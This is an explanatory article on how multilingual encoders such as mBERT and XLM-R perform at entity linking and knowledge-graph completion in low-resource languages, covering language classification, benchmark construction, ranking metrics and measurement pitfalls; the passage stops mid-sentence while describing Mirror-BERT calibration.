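# How well multilingual encoders handle entity linking and knowledge-graph completion in low-resource languages, and how the gaps are measured

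## The encoders, the two tasks and the claim to be tested

A multilingual encoder is a neural network that turns text in many languages into vectors, lists of numbers that other programs can compare or classify. Two of the best known are mBERT, which Google released in 2018, and XLM-R, which Facebook released in 2019. Each covers about a hundred languages with one set of weights, so a developer can build a Telugu classifier without training a language model from scratch.

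Many uses of such models depend on knowledge of entities, such as people, places, diseases and books. Two standard tasks test this knowledge. In entity linking, a model matches a mention (the words in a text that refer to an entity) to the right entry in a knowledge base, a catalogue of entities with identifiers, names and descriptions. In knowledge-graph completion, a model supplies the missing part of a stored fact, such as the capital of a given country. Researchers have reported that multilingual encoders do badly at both tasks, and worst in low-resource languages. A low-resource language has little training text, few knowledge-base entries or few labelled examples. It can have plenty of one of these and little of another, which causes much confusion in this field.

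### The training of mBERT and XLM-R

Both models descend from BERT, an English encoder that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced. It is a Transformer network in which the vector for each word depends on all the other words in the passage, both before and after it. Its training needs no labelled examples. A program picks 15 percent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a passage at random, and the model learns to predict the originals from the surrounding text. The program replaces 80 percent of the picked tokens with a mask marker and 10 percent with random tokens, and leaves the rest unchanged. This mixture reduces the mismatch with the text the model handles after this stage of training, which never contains the marker. BERT also learned to predict whether one sentence followed another in the source text.

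Researchers expect encoders to hold facts because encoders are trained to predict hidden words. A model fills the gap in "The capital of England is ___" more reliably if its weights store the answer. This training does much less to make the vector for "London" represent the city well. BERT puts a special classification token in front of every input, and people often use that token's vector as a summary of the whole text. Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that this vector is not a meaningful representation without further training. An off-the-shelf model is one used as released, with no further training on the task or on a knowledge base. When a test takes this vector from such a model, a low score may reflect a poor choice of vector as much as a lack of knowledge.

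Google trained mBERT with the same recipe on the 104 largest Wikipedias. The languages share a vocabulary of 110,000 word pieces, according to *BERT multilingual base model (cased)*, Hugging Face's documentation page for the released model. They have very different amounts of text. Wu and Dredze (2020), in *Are All Languages Created Equal in Multilingual BERT?*, measured the size of each Wikipedia archive and found 15.5 GB for English and 10 MB for Yoruba. Google's training procedure drew on the small Wikipedias more often than their size would warrant, but this only repeats the same few articles and adds no names or facts.

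XLM-R kept hidden-word prediction, dropped the next-sentence exercise and changed the source of text. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, filtered 2.5 TB of web pages from the CommonCrawl archive in 100 languages and built a shared vocabulary of 250,000 pieces. The vocabulary size was a deliberate choice: in a trial that held the total number of parameters constant, going from 32,000 to 256,000 pieces raised average accuracy by 2.8 percent on XNLI, a test in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They too sampled small languages more heavily. If *n* is the number of sentences available in a language, its share of the training batches is proportional to

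$$n^{\alpha}, \quad \alpha = 0.3.$$

English has about 200 times as many tokens as Swahili in the XLM-R corpus. If token counts are roughly proportional to sentence counts, the exponent reduces that ratio to about five.

The web held far more text than Wikipedia for most small languages. Mongolian has 6 million tokens in Wikipedia and 248 million in CommonCrawl, so by training text it is low-resource for mBERT and much less so for XLM-R. The extra text seems to have helped. After training on English examples only, mBERT scored 82.1 percent on XNLI in English and 50.4 in Swahili, while the base version of XLM-R scored 85.8 and 66.5. The performance gap, the difference between a model's scores in two languages on the same task, fell from 31.7 points to 19.3. XLM-R base also has more parameters and a larger vocabulary than mBERT, so the extra text may not explain all of the improvement. Some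 of the languages XLM-R covers still have little training text. Conneau and colleagues put the usual minimum for training a BERT model at a few hundred MiB of text, and their corpus has about 100 MiB each for Assamese and Oromo.

Wu and Dredze did the broadest early study of how uneven training text affects entity-related tasks. They trained mBERT further on labelled data in 99 languages for named-entity recognition, which means marking the names in a sentence and their types. In the 30 percent of languages with the smallest Wikipedias, mBERT did much worse than an older system without BERT, and in the very smallest it fell more than ten points behind. They caution that their statistics show a correlation and don't establish its cause, since the languages with small Wikipedias also had few labelled sentences. Named-entity recognition is also a different and easier task than entity linking,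 which requires identifying the entity a name refers to.

### Successors, and the long life of the old models

Among the newer encoders, *mmBERT* (Marone, Weller and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest language coverage. The researchers trained it on 3 trillion tokens, starting with 60 languages and widening to 110. They added the remaining 1,700 or so only in a short final phase, when the model had already learned related languages. In their example, learning Icelandic first helps the model learn Faroese. *MrBERT* (Tamayo, Lacunza and colleagues, 2026) covers 35 languages, with an emphasis on Spanish and Catalan.

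| | mBERT | XLM-R base | mmBERT base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2018 | 2019 | 2025 |
| Languages | 104 | 100 | 1,833 |
| Main training text | Wikipedia | filtered web pages | filtered web pages, with code, papers and Wikipedia |
| Vocabulary | 110,000 pieces | 250,000 pieces | that of Google's Gemma 2 model |
| Parameters | 172 million | 270 million | 307 million |

On XTREME, a collection of multilingual tests, mmBERT base averages 72.8 against 70.4 for XLM-R base. But XLM-R base leads by 61.4 to 58.2 on WikiANN, which tests named-entity recognition on Wikipedia text and is the only XTREME task that concerns entities. Marone and colleagues think that a tokenizer that handles the spaces before words differently would probably help. WikiANN results also vary between evaluations. In their comparison, the small mmBERT trails Multilingual MiniLM, a compact model distilled from XLM-R, by about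 five points. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) ran the same two models through one pipeline on 26 languages and found mmBERT ahead by half a point. A newer model with a better average may therefore not handle names better.

mBERT and XLM-R are still used as baselines. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) evaluates both. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026) trains XLM-R and LaBSE, another multilingual encoder, on the same documents to find personal data. XLM-R scores 4.4 points higher on one test suite and 2.5 points higher on another.

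*LTZGLUE* (Plum, Körner and colleagues, 2026), a Luxembourgish benchmark, shows why one would still want both. Plum and colleagues trained several encoders further on its eight tasks. In named-entity recognition, mmBERT reached an F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) of 90.4, mBERT 83.1 and XLM-R base 79.6. The older and smaller mBERT beat XLM-R on seven of the eight tasks, though on some of them the scores varied so much between runs that the order means little. One likely reason, which they did not test, is that Luxembourgish is among mBERT's Wikipedias but absent from the published list of XLM-R's training languages. The eight tasks include neither entity linking nor knowledge-graph completion, as benchmarks for small languages usually stop at recognising names.

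### The two tasks, from input to score

A full entity-linking system finds the mentions in a text, lists candidate entities for each and picks one. Most tests of encoders supply the mention and score only the last step. For the Japanese mention 予防接種 ("vaccination"), for example, the correct output is C0042196, the concept's identifier in UMLS, a large medical vocabulary. UMLS groups the concept's names in several languages under this identifier, including the English "vaccination" and "active immunization" and the Spanish "vacunación".

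Suppose the candidate set, the entities the model must choose from, has three entries with the English names "vaccination", "incubation period" and "bone fracture". The encoder turns the mention and the three names into vectors. A program then computes the cosine similarity between the mention's vector and each of the others, a number that is 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. Say it gets 0.62 for "incubation period", 0.58 for "vaccination" and 0.41 for "bone fracture". The right entry, "vaccination", ranks second, so the model has missed. The match would have been trivial if the candidate list had included the Japanese name, so the score depends on the make-up of the test as well as on the model. Real tests have many thousands of candidates, and in some of them the sentence around the mention matters too, since "Paris" can be a city or a prince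 of Troy.

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as {England, capital, London}. To test knowledge-graph completion, the tester hides the object and asks the model to complete {England, capital, ?}. The model scores every candidate, say London, Manchester, Leeds and York, and the tester notes the rank of London. If London ranks first, the model is correct. The tester can then pose the same question in Spanish, {Inglaterra, capital, ?}, with Spanish names for the candidates. If "Londres" ranks third, the model has done worse on the same fact in Spanish. The performance gap is the difference between the two languages over many such facts.

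Some questions have more than one right answer. The Japanese edition of DBpedia, a knowledge graph drawn from Wikipedia, lists three genres for *The Tale of Genji*, while the English edition lists one. Ranking one true genre above another is not a mistake, so testers commonly remove the other known answers from the model's list before they calculate the rank of the one being tested.

### Scoring a ranked list

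Both tasks end in a list of ranks, one for each test item, and four measures turn that list into a score. P@1, or precision at 1, is the share of items whose top-ranked answer is correct. Hits@*k* is the share of items whose correct answer stands among the first *k*. Recall@*k* is, strictly, the share of all correct answers that the first *k* places contain; when every item has exactly one correct answer, it equals Hits@*k*. The mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, averages one divided by the rank *r* of the correct answer over all *N* items:

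$$\mathrm{MRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}.$$

This example uses five test items in each of two invented languages. The correct answers rank 1, 3, 2, 12 and 1 in language A, and all rank 2 in language B.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| P@1 (also Hits@1, Recall@1) | 2 of 5 = 40% | 0 of 5 = 0% |
| Hits@3 (also Recall@3) | 4 of 5 = 80% | 5 of 5 = 100% |
| Hits@10 (also Recall@10) | 4 of 5 = 80% | 5 of 5 = 100% |
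| MRR | (1 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1/12 + 1) / 5 = 0.58 | (5 × 1/2) / 5 = 0.50 |

The model's P@1 is zero in language B. Its Hits@3 is higher there than in language A, and its MRR is similar in both. These results are all correct, but the metrics suit different uses. P@1 suits a system that acts on the first answer without a person checking it, and Hits@10 suits one that shows a person a short list.

The names of the measures vary between papers. "Accuracy" in this literature usually means P@1. "Precision@5" often means Hits@5, although strict precision@5 cannot exceed 20 percent for an item with one correct answer. MRR needs a complete ranking, so papers whose method produces only a partial list leave it out. A rank means little without the size of the candidate set, because tenth place among 2 million English entities is a far better result than tenth place among 32,000 Estonian ones.

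### Where the claim comes from

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) make the claim in its usual form in the related-work section of *Prix-LM*, a paper about improving XLM-R by training it further on facts from DBpedia. To motivate that work, they write that mBERT and XLM-R, as released, "fail" at multilingual tasks that demand a lot of knowledge, such as entity linking and knowledge-graph completion, and that the failure is worst in low-resource languages. For evidence they cite a single paper, which three of them co-wrote.

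That paper, *Learning Domain-Specialised Representations for Cross-Lingual Biomedical Entity Linking* (Liu, Vulić and colleagues, 2021), tested entity linking in medicine on a benchmark called XL-BEL. It calls UMLS a knowledge graph but uses it as a catalogue of names, and none of its models has to predict missing facts. XL-BEL's ten languages are English, Spanish, German, Finnish, Russian, Turkish, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Thai.

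None of the ten languages, which include German and Japanese, is low-resource by amount of training text. The smallest of them in XLM-R's corpus is Turkish, with 20.9 GiB, compared with 1.6 GiB for Swahili and 0.6 GiB for Lao. Liu and colleagues use "resource-poor" to mean short of medical data. English supplies 69.6 percent of the names in UMLS, Spanish 10.7 percent and French 2.2 percent, and Thai does not appear at all. That shortage is reasonable to study, but the result does not carry over to languages with little training text.

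Zhou and colleagues' experiments provide some of the missing evidence. They tested entity linking in Telugu, Lao and Marathi, which do have little text by XLM-R's standards, and the two encoders got between 0.1 and 8.0 percent of mentions right. The team had first briefly trained both encoders further on frequent English words, which makes their vectors easier to compare, so the encoders were not quite off-the-shelf.

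There is less support for the claim in knowledge-graph completion. The paper's main test compares the new model with three older methods built for knowledge graphs, but not with mBERT or XLM-R. The closest evidence is a fill-in-the-blank test of XLM-R as released, limited to single-token answers. XLM-R answered 21.0 percent correctly in English, 20.5 percent in Turkish and 5.6 percent in Finnish. "Fail" is a poor summary of these results, because Finnish is far behind English but Turkish is almost level with it, even though Finnish has more than twice as much text as Turkish in XLM-R's corpus.

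The two halves of the claim therefore need separate evidence, and so does the qualification about low-resource languages. Gathering or checking that evidence starts with choosing the languages and identifying the resource each one lacks. The next steps are to test each task separately and combine the per-language scores into a measure of the gap. Experiments can then look for the gap's causes. The question of whether the gap is unfair to the people who speak the language comes last, because the answer depends on all the earlier steps.

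## Choosing the languages to compare

Researchers apply the label "low-resource" to very different languages. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, searched the titles and abstracts of 80,314 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. They found 1,073 languages that authors had called low-resource or something similar, with anywhere from a few hundred speakers to more than a billion. If a study compares English with languages that share only this label, a gap could come from a shortage of any of several resources. The tester therefore has to decide which resources to count before choosing languages.

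### Six classes from two counts

Researchers usually start with the classification that Joshi, Santy and colleagues published in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (2020). They sorted 2,485 languages by the number of labelled datasets in the catalogues of two distributors, LDC and ELRA, and by the number of Wikipedia pages, which they used as a measure of unlabelled text.

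| Class | Name | What the languages have | Languages | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | almost nothing | 2,191 | Warlpiri, Dahalo |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | some text, almost no labelled data | 222 | Cherokee, Bhojpuri |
| 2 | Hopefuls | a few labelled datasets | 19 | Zulu, Lao, Irish |
| 3 | Rising Stars | a strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | Indonesian, Hebrew |
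| 4 | Underdogs | much text, less labelled data than class 5 | 18 | Russian, Hungarian, Korean |
| 5 | Winners | plenty of both | 7 | English, German, Japanese |

Other researchers merge the classes into broader bands. *MLAIRE* (2026), a protocol for testing multilingual search, classifies classes 0 to 2 as low-resource, class 3 as mid-resource and the rest as high-resource. A language without a class counts as low-resource if it has fewer than a million parallel sentence pairs.

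A language's class depends on which catalogues one searches. Ranathunga and de Silva (2022), in *Some Languages are More Equal than Others*, added the datasets on Hugging Face, a public repository, and 87 languages changed class, 84 of them upwards. Welsh rose from class 1 to class 3, and Azerbaijani from class 1 to class 4. Languages in the same class can also differ greatly. Gujarati and Gorontalo are both in Joshi's class 1, but mBERT and XLM-R both cover Gujarati, which has 56 million native speakers, and neither covers Gorontalo, which has one million.

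The number of Wikipedia pages also often misrepresents how much text an African language has, according to *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025). Web text from Common Crawl is a better guide if its languages have been correctly identified by software. Some recent classifications use web text alone. *BYOL* (2026) uses FineWeb2, a cleaned collection of web pages, and classifies a language as extremely low-resource if it has at most 5 million words there, low-resource if it has up to 2 billion, and high-resource if it has more than 100 billion. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025) also relies on FineWeb2, and puts German in the top group but Dutch, Danish, Finnish, Greek and Thai in the middle one.

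Massoud and Ahmadi compared Joshi's classes with an index of their own. They counted corpora, models, benchmarks, grammars, dictionaries and parallel text for 8,168 languages, and combined the six counts into a score from 0 to 100. For 96.2 percent of pairs of languages in different classes, the language in the higher class has the higher score. But the classes explain only 61 percent of the variation in scores, and scores within class 0 range from 0 to 60.

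Their most useful result for choosing languages is that the combined score predicted performance less well than the single most relevant count. For machine translation, the rank correlation with performance was 0.49 for corpus coverage alone and 0.37 for a combination with weights fitted to the task. None of their five tasks involves entities, but the result suggests that a study of entity linking or knowledge-graph completion should count the names in the knowledge base.

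### Counting names in a knowledge base

Mbengue, Monnin and colleagues (2026) made such a count in *Which Are the Low-Resource Languages of the Semantic Web?* for three knowledge graphs: DBpedia, BabelNet (which merges Wikipedia with the dictionary WordNet) and Wikidata, which volunteers edit. For each language, they counted the entities with a label in that language and the Wikipedia articles. They then used a clustering program to sort the languages into six groups, to match Joshi's six classes.

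The two counts rise together in DBpedia, which takes its facts from the information boxes in Wikipedia articles. In Wikidata, languages tend to have many more labelled entities than articles. The groups agree only partly with Joshi's, scoring 0.63 for DBpedia, 0.60 for BabelNet and 0.56 for Wikidata on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means unrelated ones. Much of this agreement comes from the many languages that have almost nothing in any of the sources.

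Mbengue and colleagues then propose a definition that does not depend on clustering. Let $E(l)$ be the number of entities with a label in language $l$, and $W(l)$ the number of Wikipedia articles in it. A language is low-resource if it is in the bottom quarter on both counts:

$$E(l) < Q_1(E) \quad \text{and} \quad W(l) < Q_1(W),$$

where $Q_1$ is the first quartile over all languages that appear in both sources. High-resource languages lie above the third quartile on both counts, and medium-resource languages lie between the quartiles on both. A written language that is absent from either source is "missing", which is the fate of most of them. A language that is rich on one count and poor on the other gets no category. Those languages are the most useful ones for an experiment, because they let a tester separate the effects of two resources.

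In *Adapters for Enhanced Modeling of Multilingual Knowledge and Text*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2022) calculated what percentage of 1.55 million Wikidata entities, and what percentage of 1,422 relations, has a label in a given language.

| Language | Script | Entities with a label | Relations with a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Latin | 98.5% | 90.7% |
| Irish | Latin | 78.4% | 25.2% |
| Swahili | Latin | 50.4% | 0.6% |
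| Japanese | Japanese | 37.5% | 77.5% |
| Greek | Greek | 19.5% | 46.5% |
| Macedonian | Cyrillic | 16.5% | 95.1% |
| Marathi | Devanagari | 13.4% | 17.4% |

Swahili has names for half the entities but for only about nine of the 1,422 relations. A tester who wants to ask for a country's capital in Swahili will often have names for the country and the city, but probably no label for "capital". Macedonian has the opposite problem, with names for many relations but few entities. Either language could be called low-resource or well supplied, depending on whether one counts entity names or relation names.

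Swahili also has labels for a larger share of entities than Japanese, one of Joshi's seven Winners, probably because of script. An editor or a program can copy a name like "Angela Merkel" from English into Swahili unchanged, but someone has to transcribe it for Japanese. Most of the Latin-script languages in Hou's list have labels for more than half the entities. Russian, with 54.4 percent, is the only language in another script that does.

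These percentages are probably too high for every language, because Hou and colleagues kept only entities with labels in more than ten of the 84 languages they considered, which favours famous entities.

Language codes can also distort such counts. Hou's list gives Norwegian 0.0 percent of entity labels, although the same researchers built a test of 2,717 facts in Bokmål, the main written form of Norwegian. The labels are probably under another code. Massoud and Ahmadi found a similar problem with Malay, which scores only 24 on their index because most datasets and models label shared Malay-Indonesian material as Indonesian, which ranks eleventh. Anyone who picks languages from a table should check the codes first.

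### How benchmark builders chose their languages

To get a variety of languages for XL-BEL, the medical linking benchmark, Liu and colleagues included some close to English (Spanish and German), some distant from it (such as Thai and Chinese) and some in between. Turkish is in between because it uses the Latin script but its grammar differs from that of English. They left out Portuguese and Italian, which they considered too similar to Spanish to add anything new.

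Basque was also dropped from the benchmark. The test items come from Wikipedia links to concepts in UMLS, which lists animal and plant species in detail. The Basque items were mostly species, so a score on them would have measured knowledge of biology more than of medicine. Dropping them was sensible, but it shows why benchmarks of this type rarely include languages with little text. Each language needed 1,000 mentions whose wording differed from the title of the linked article. Spanish had 22,162 and Thai had 2,480, so a language with a much smaller Wikipedia might not have had enough.

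*Prix-LM* (Zhou and colleagues) tests low-resource entity linking only on Telugu, Lao and Marathi. Zhou, Rijhwani and colleagues (2020) built these three datasets from Wikipedia links for *Improving Candidate Generation for Low-resource Cross-lingual Entity Linking*. That paper also used four datasets, including Tigrinya and Oromo, from LORELEI, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The *Prix-LM* test includes no high-resource language, so it can show that scores are low but not how far they fall below English on comparable items.

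For knowledge-graph completion, *Prix-LM* uses nine languages from DBpedia, ordered by distance from English. It describes Finnish, Estonian, Turkish and Hungarian as relatively low-resource because each has fewer than a million Wikipedia articles. But Hungarian is in Joshi's class 4, and the Finnish graph has 634,000 triples against 618,000 for German. Only Estonian, with 66,000 triples, is clearly short of facts.

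Most research on multilingual completion uses a smaller set of languages. *In Data or Invisible* (Mbengue, 2026) reviewed publications from 2020 to 2025 and found that most relied on two benchmarks, DBP-5L and EPKG, without testing the choice of languages from which a model could borrow facts. DBP-5L covers English, French, Spanish, Japanese and Greek. The Greek portion is the smallest, with 1,082 test facts against 5,984 for English. Greek has few knowledge-base entries but a moderate amount of text.

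Hou and colleagues extended the DBP-5L test to 22 languages by adding those with the most entity labels. They trained on the original five and called 15 of the new ones zero-shot, because the final training on the task included no examples in them. The 15 include German, Dutch, Danish, Italian, Russian and Chinese. Since these languages were chosen for having many labels, the results show how well a model performs without training examples for the task, which is a different problem from a shortage of text or names. Hou and colleagues nevertheless present the results as evidence about low-resource languages that have no knowledge graph.

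### Script, family and closeness to English

Script, language family and closeness to English tend to vary along with resources, and each can produce a gap even where data is plentiful. An encoder can link the German word "Diabetes" by its letters alone because English spells it the same way, but it cannot do this in Thai. Related languages share vocabulary and grammar, so an encoder can use some of what it learned from Hindi on Marathi. Closeness to English matters because English has the most text in XLM-R's training data and supplies most of the names in many knowledge bases.

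These properties are hard to separate in the existing benchmarks. The text-poor languages in the linking test, Telugu, Lao and Marathi, all use non-Latin scripts, so the test cannot isolate the effect of script. In the *Prix-LM* completion test, the four "low-resource" languages are all Uralic or Turkic, while the others, except Japanese, are Indo-European like English. If Hungarian scores below Italian, it could be because its graph is smaller or because it is less closely related to English. XL-BEL is a little better because it includes Turkish and Finnish, which share a script with English but are unrelated to it.

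### Unseen languages and languages with little text

Encoders can also do badly on a language because it was missing from their training data. Ranathunga and de Silva recounted Joshi's classes and found that mBERT or XLM-R covers every language in class 3, but only 44 percent of class 2 and 8 percent of class 1. A "low-resource" group drawn from classes 0 to 2 therefore mixes languages that had a little training data with many that had none.

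A single test can mix languages an encoder was trained on with languages it wasn't. Lao is among XLM-R's training languages but not mBERT's. Liu and colleagues ran XL-BEL with the older, uncased release of mBERT, and Google added Thai only in the later, cased release, so the near-zero Thai scores of their mBERT models don't show what an encoder learns from a small amount of Thai.

Papers also use "unseen" in different senses. Hou and colleagues apply it to Esperanto and Volapük, which were absent from both stages of their own training. But they tested XLM-R only on Esperanto and mBERT only on Volapük, and each encoder's original training data included the language it was tested on. A language that is truly new to the encoder is a harder case, especially if its script is also new. The tokenizer may then have no pieces for the letters and replace every word with the same "unknown" marker, so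 that all names look alike. Testers can check for this first by counting the unknown markers in each language.

### A language set for a new study

A new study can separate these causes by comparing nine well-chosen languages with English. In the table, "text" is the number of tokens, in millions, in XLM-R's training corpus. The token counts come from Conneau and colleagues and the label shares from Hou and colleagues.

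| Language | Family | Script | Text | Entity labels | Relation labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | Austronesian | Latin | 22,704 | 65.2% | 48.2% |
| Tagalog | Austronesian | Latin | 556 | 16.4% | 7.2% |
| Russian | Slavic | Cyrillic | 23,408 | 54.4% | 88.6% |
| Macedonian | Slavic | Cyrillic | 449 | 16.5% | 95.1% |
| Hindi | Indo-Aryan | Devanagari | 1,715 | 14.8% | 13.3% |
| Marathi | Indo-Aryan | Devanagari | 175 | 13.4% | 17.4% |
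| Swahili | Bantu | Latin | 275 | 50.4% | 0.6% |
| Kinyarwanda | Bantu | Latin | 0 | not counted | not counted |
| Serbian | Slavic | Cyrillic or Latin | 843 | 23.3% | 92.6% |

The main comparison uses the languages in the top four rows. Tagalog has about a fortieth as much text as Indonesian, and Macedonian about a fiftieth as much as Russian, but each pair shares a script and language family. Indonesian and Russian have nearly equal amounts of text, and Tagalog and Macedonian match on both text and entity labels. If scores drop by a similar amount from the higher-resource to the lower-resource language in both families, resources are the likely cause. If Macedonian scores well below Tagalog, script is the main suspected cause.

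This choice also reverses the usual link between script and family. The languages in Latin script are unrelated to English, while Russian and Macedonian, which use Cyrillic, are distantly related to it. Family ties to English therefore could not explain a higher score for Indonesian and Tagalog, although Tagalog's many Spanish and English loanwords might help a little.

The amount of text and the share of entity labels fall together in those four languages, so the design needs other pairs to separate their effects. Hindi has ten times as much text as Marathi but almost the same share of entity labels, so a difference in their scores would be evidence that the amount of text matters. Swahili and Tagalog use the same script, but Swahili has half as much text and three times the share of entity labels. If Swahili scores higher, the extra labels are a plausible reason. This comparison is weaker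 than the others because the two languages come from different families.

Kinyarwanda is included because neither mBERT nor XLM-R was trained on it. It is related to Swahili and uses the same alphabet, so comparing the two gives an estimate of how much a little training data helps. Serbian allows the cleanest test of the effect of script. Its speakers use both Cyrillic and Latin, and a simple program can convert one into the other, so a tester can pose the same questions in both alphabets. The comparison is still imperfect because XLM-R was also trained on Croatian, which is nearly the same language in Latin script.

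The uneven relation labels would spoil a completion test, but they are cheap to fix. A tester can pick perhaps thirty common relations and pay speakers to translate their names into all nine languages. There are too many entity names to do the same for them, so the test should use only entities that have a label in every language. These entities will be famous, and the tester should check that the mix of people, places and species is the same throughout, to avoid the problem Liu and colleagues had with Basque.

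The matching holds only for XLM-R. mBERT was trained on Wikipedia, where Tagalog and Macedonian may have quite different amounts of text, so a study of mBERT would have to match languages again by the size of their Wikipedias.

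## Measuring entity linking by matching names

The simplest test of entity linking extends the vaccination example to a whole knowledge base. The tester runs every name through the encoder once and stores the vectors. Each mention then goes through the same encoder on its own, without the sentence around it, and a program finds the stored vector closest to it. If $f(x)$ is the vector for a string $x$ and $\mathcal{A}$ is the list of stored names, the program picks the name

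$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \cos\big(f(m), f(a)\big)$$

for the mention $m$ and answers with the entity that owns it. The usual score is P@1. The procedure needs no labelled training data, so a tester can apply it to a model exactly as released.

### The items in XL-BEL

For the English part of the medical benchmark XL-BEL, Liu and colleagues used WikiMed, an existing dataset that connects Wikipedia links to UMLS. For the other nine languages, they collected sentences with linked words from a June 2020 copy of Wikipedia and kept each link whose page corresponded to a UMLS concept. For example, the word "Inkubationszeit" in a German sentence about COVID-19 links to an article whose English counterpart, "Incubation period", has a UMLS identifier, so they assign that identifier to the German word.

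The team then kept one example of each distinct wording and removed mentions identical to their article's title, since a plain string comparison would solve those. They drew the test items at random from the rest.

The title filter removed 59 percent of the distinct Korean mentions, 51 percent of the Thai and 43 percent of the English, but only 12 percent of the Spanish and 1.4 percent of the German. The German figure is so low that the comparison with titles may have failed, perhaps because of capital letters. If so, the German test contains easy items that the filter removed from the other tests.

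Liu and colleagues' candidates were the UMLS concepts that occur in WikiMed, which are 62,531 of the roughly 4.2 million concepts in UMLS and have 399,931 names. Mustafa, Dima and colleagues (2024) recounted the published file in *Leveraging Wikidata for Biomedical Entity Linking in a Low-Resource Setting* and found 62,094 concepts. Many of the names are repeats, and only 260,633 name-concept pairs are distinct. Repeats don't affect P@1, but they can lower precision@5 by filling several of the first five places.

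### The languages of the candidate names

Most of the candidate names in XL-BEL are English, as in UMLS as a whole, where only 1.6 percent of the names are German, 0.5 percent Chinese and 0.2 percent Finnish. For an English mention such as "high blood pressure", the encoder therefore only has to find a similar English phrase. A Finnish mention usually has no Finnish name to match, so the encoder has to link it to an English one. XL-BEL therefore tests synonym matching in English but something close to translation in the other languages.

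Mustafa and colleagues measured how much the candidate list matters for German. They found only 11.8 percent of the German test pairs word for word in the original list, so they replaced it with 671,797 German names from Wikidata and ran the same models again. The models included SapBERT, which Liu's team had trained further on UMLS synonyms, and ScispaCy, which in this role uses no neural network and compares strings by the three-letter fragments they share.

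| German items of XL-BEL | Original list | Wikidata list in German |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the list | 62,094 | 599,330 |
| Test items whose concept is in the list | 99.8% | 81.0% |
| Test pairs in the list word for word | 11.8% | 33.8% |
| P@1, SapBERT | 34.6% | 46.2% |
| P@1, three-letter fragments | 28.6% | 49.2% |

Although the new list has almost ten times as many concepts that could confuse the model and lacks the right answer for a fifth of the items, both scores rose sharply, and the fragment matcher overtook SapBERT. The German score on XL-BEL thus partly measures UMLS. The low score is relevant to a hospital that has to use UMLS, but it is weak evidence about what the encoder has learned of German.

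Coverage also caps the score. On WikiMed-DE-BEL, a larger German test, SapBERT scored 14.6 percent with the original list, which contains only 37.1 percent of the tested concepts. With the Wikidata list, which contains 97.6 percent of them, it scored 78.5 percent. Computing coverage for each language is a good first step in checking a reported gap, as it requires no model.

### A floor effect in the base model

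XLM-R base, as released, got 10 of 1,000 English items right (1.0 percent) and between zero and four in each of the other nine languages. The gap between English and Thai was therefore one point, but that doesn't mean the model serves Thai nearly as well as English, because scores in every language were too close to zero for a gap to show (a floor effect). Liu and colleagues call the result random-level. Ten hits are a little better than chance, since a random guess among 62,531 concepts would almost never be right, but they are far too few for comparing languages.

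XLM-R large, a bigger network trained on the same text as the base model, scored 73.0 percent in English, 20.7 in Spanish, 7.8 in German and 0.9 in Thai. Its gap between English and Thai is 72.1 points, whereas the base model's scores show no gap.

It is hard to believe that the base model can match almost no English medical terms while the large model can match most of them. The German scores are also doubtful. An encoder gives identical strings identical vectors, so a search by cosine similarity should find nearly all of the 11.8 percent of test pairs that appear verbatim in the list. XLM-R base scored 0.0 percent in German and XLM-R large 7.8 percent, both below what exact lookup would score, which points to a problem with the measurement. Differences in capitalisation could explain some of the shortfall, as could a similarity measure that rewards long vectors.

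Scores for mBERT also disagree between papers. In Liu and colleagues' run, it found the right English concept among its first five answers for 1.7 percent of items. *BioELX* (Wang, Dima and colleagues, 2026) lists it at 29.1 percent in English for the first answer alone. Most of that paper's figures for older models come from two earlier papers, one of which is *Controllable Contrastive Generation for Multilingual Biomedical Entity Linking* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2023). Using a release of mBERT other than Liu's uncased one, or extracting the vector differently, could account for much of the difference.

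The treatment of ties can also affect results. In their own runs, Wang and colleagues count a mention as correct if the right concept is among several that share the top score. This rule favors models that give many names the same vector, so testers should state how they handle ties.

### From many vectors to one

An encoder produces a vector for every token, but the test needs one vector for the whole name. The tester can use the vector of the classification token, which comes first in the input, or average all the token vectors. Liu and colleagues used the first-token vector from the last layer. Their published code, copied in RENCI-NER's *SapBERT*, cuts names off at 25 tokens and takes the vector before it passes through the "pooler", a small extra layer that BERT applies after the last one.

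Neither the first-token vector nor the average of the token vectors is reliable with a model as released. In *Fast, Effective, and Self-Supervised*, Liu, Vulić and colleagues (2021) compared the similarity of English word vectors with human ratings of how similar the words are. BERT's first-token vectors reached a rank correlation of 0.105 and its averaged vectors 0.267. On sentence pairs, averaging raised BERT's correlation from 0.314 to 0.493 but lowered that of RoBERTa, the English model whose training recipe XLM-R follows, from 0.289 to 0.180. A tester therefore can't assume that averaging will improve XLM-R's results.

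Both methods share a problem, which is that the vectors of an untuned encoder lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated strings have a very high cosine similarity. If every name in the list has a similarity between 0.97 and 0.99 to the mention, the ranking depends on differences in the third decimal place, which may reflect length or punctuation more than meaning. The encoder may hold useful information about the names that this way of comparing vectors doesn't reveal.

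### Mirror-BERT calibration

Mirror-BERT, the method that this second paper introduced, spreads the vectors out without telling the model anything about synonyms or translations. It has three steps:

1. Take about 10,000 strings, such as the most frequent words of a language, and make a copy of each.
2. Run both copies through the encoder with dropout on, which sets a random tenth of the values inside the network to zero. The two copies get slightly different vectors. For phrases and sentences, the method also masks a few consecutive characters in one copy.
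3. Adjust the weights so that the two copies of a string move closer together and all other strings in the batch move away.

The third step minimises the loss

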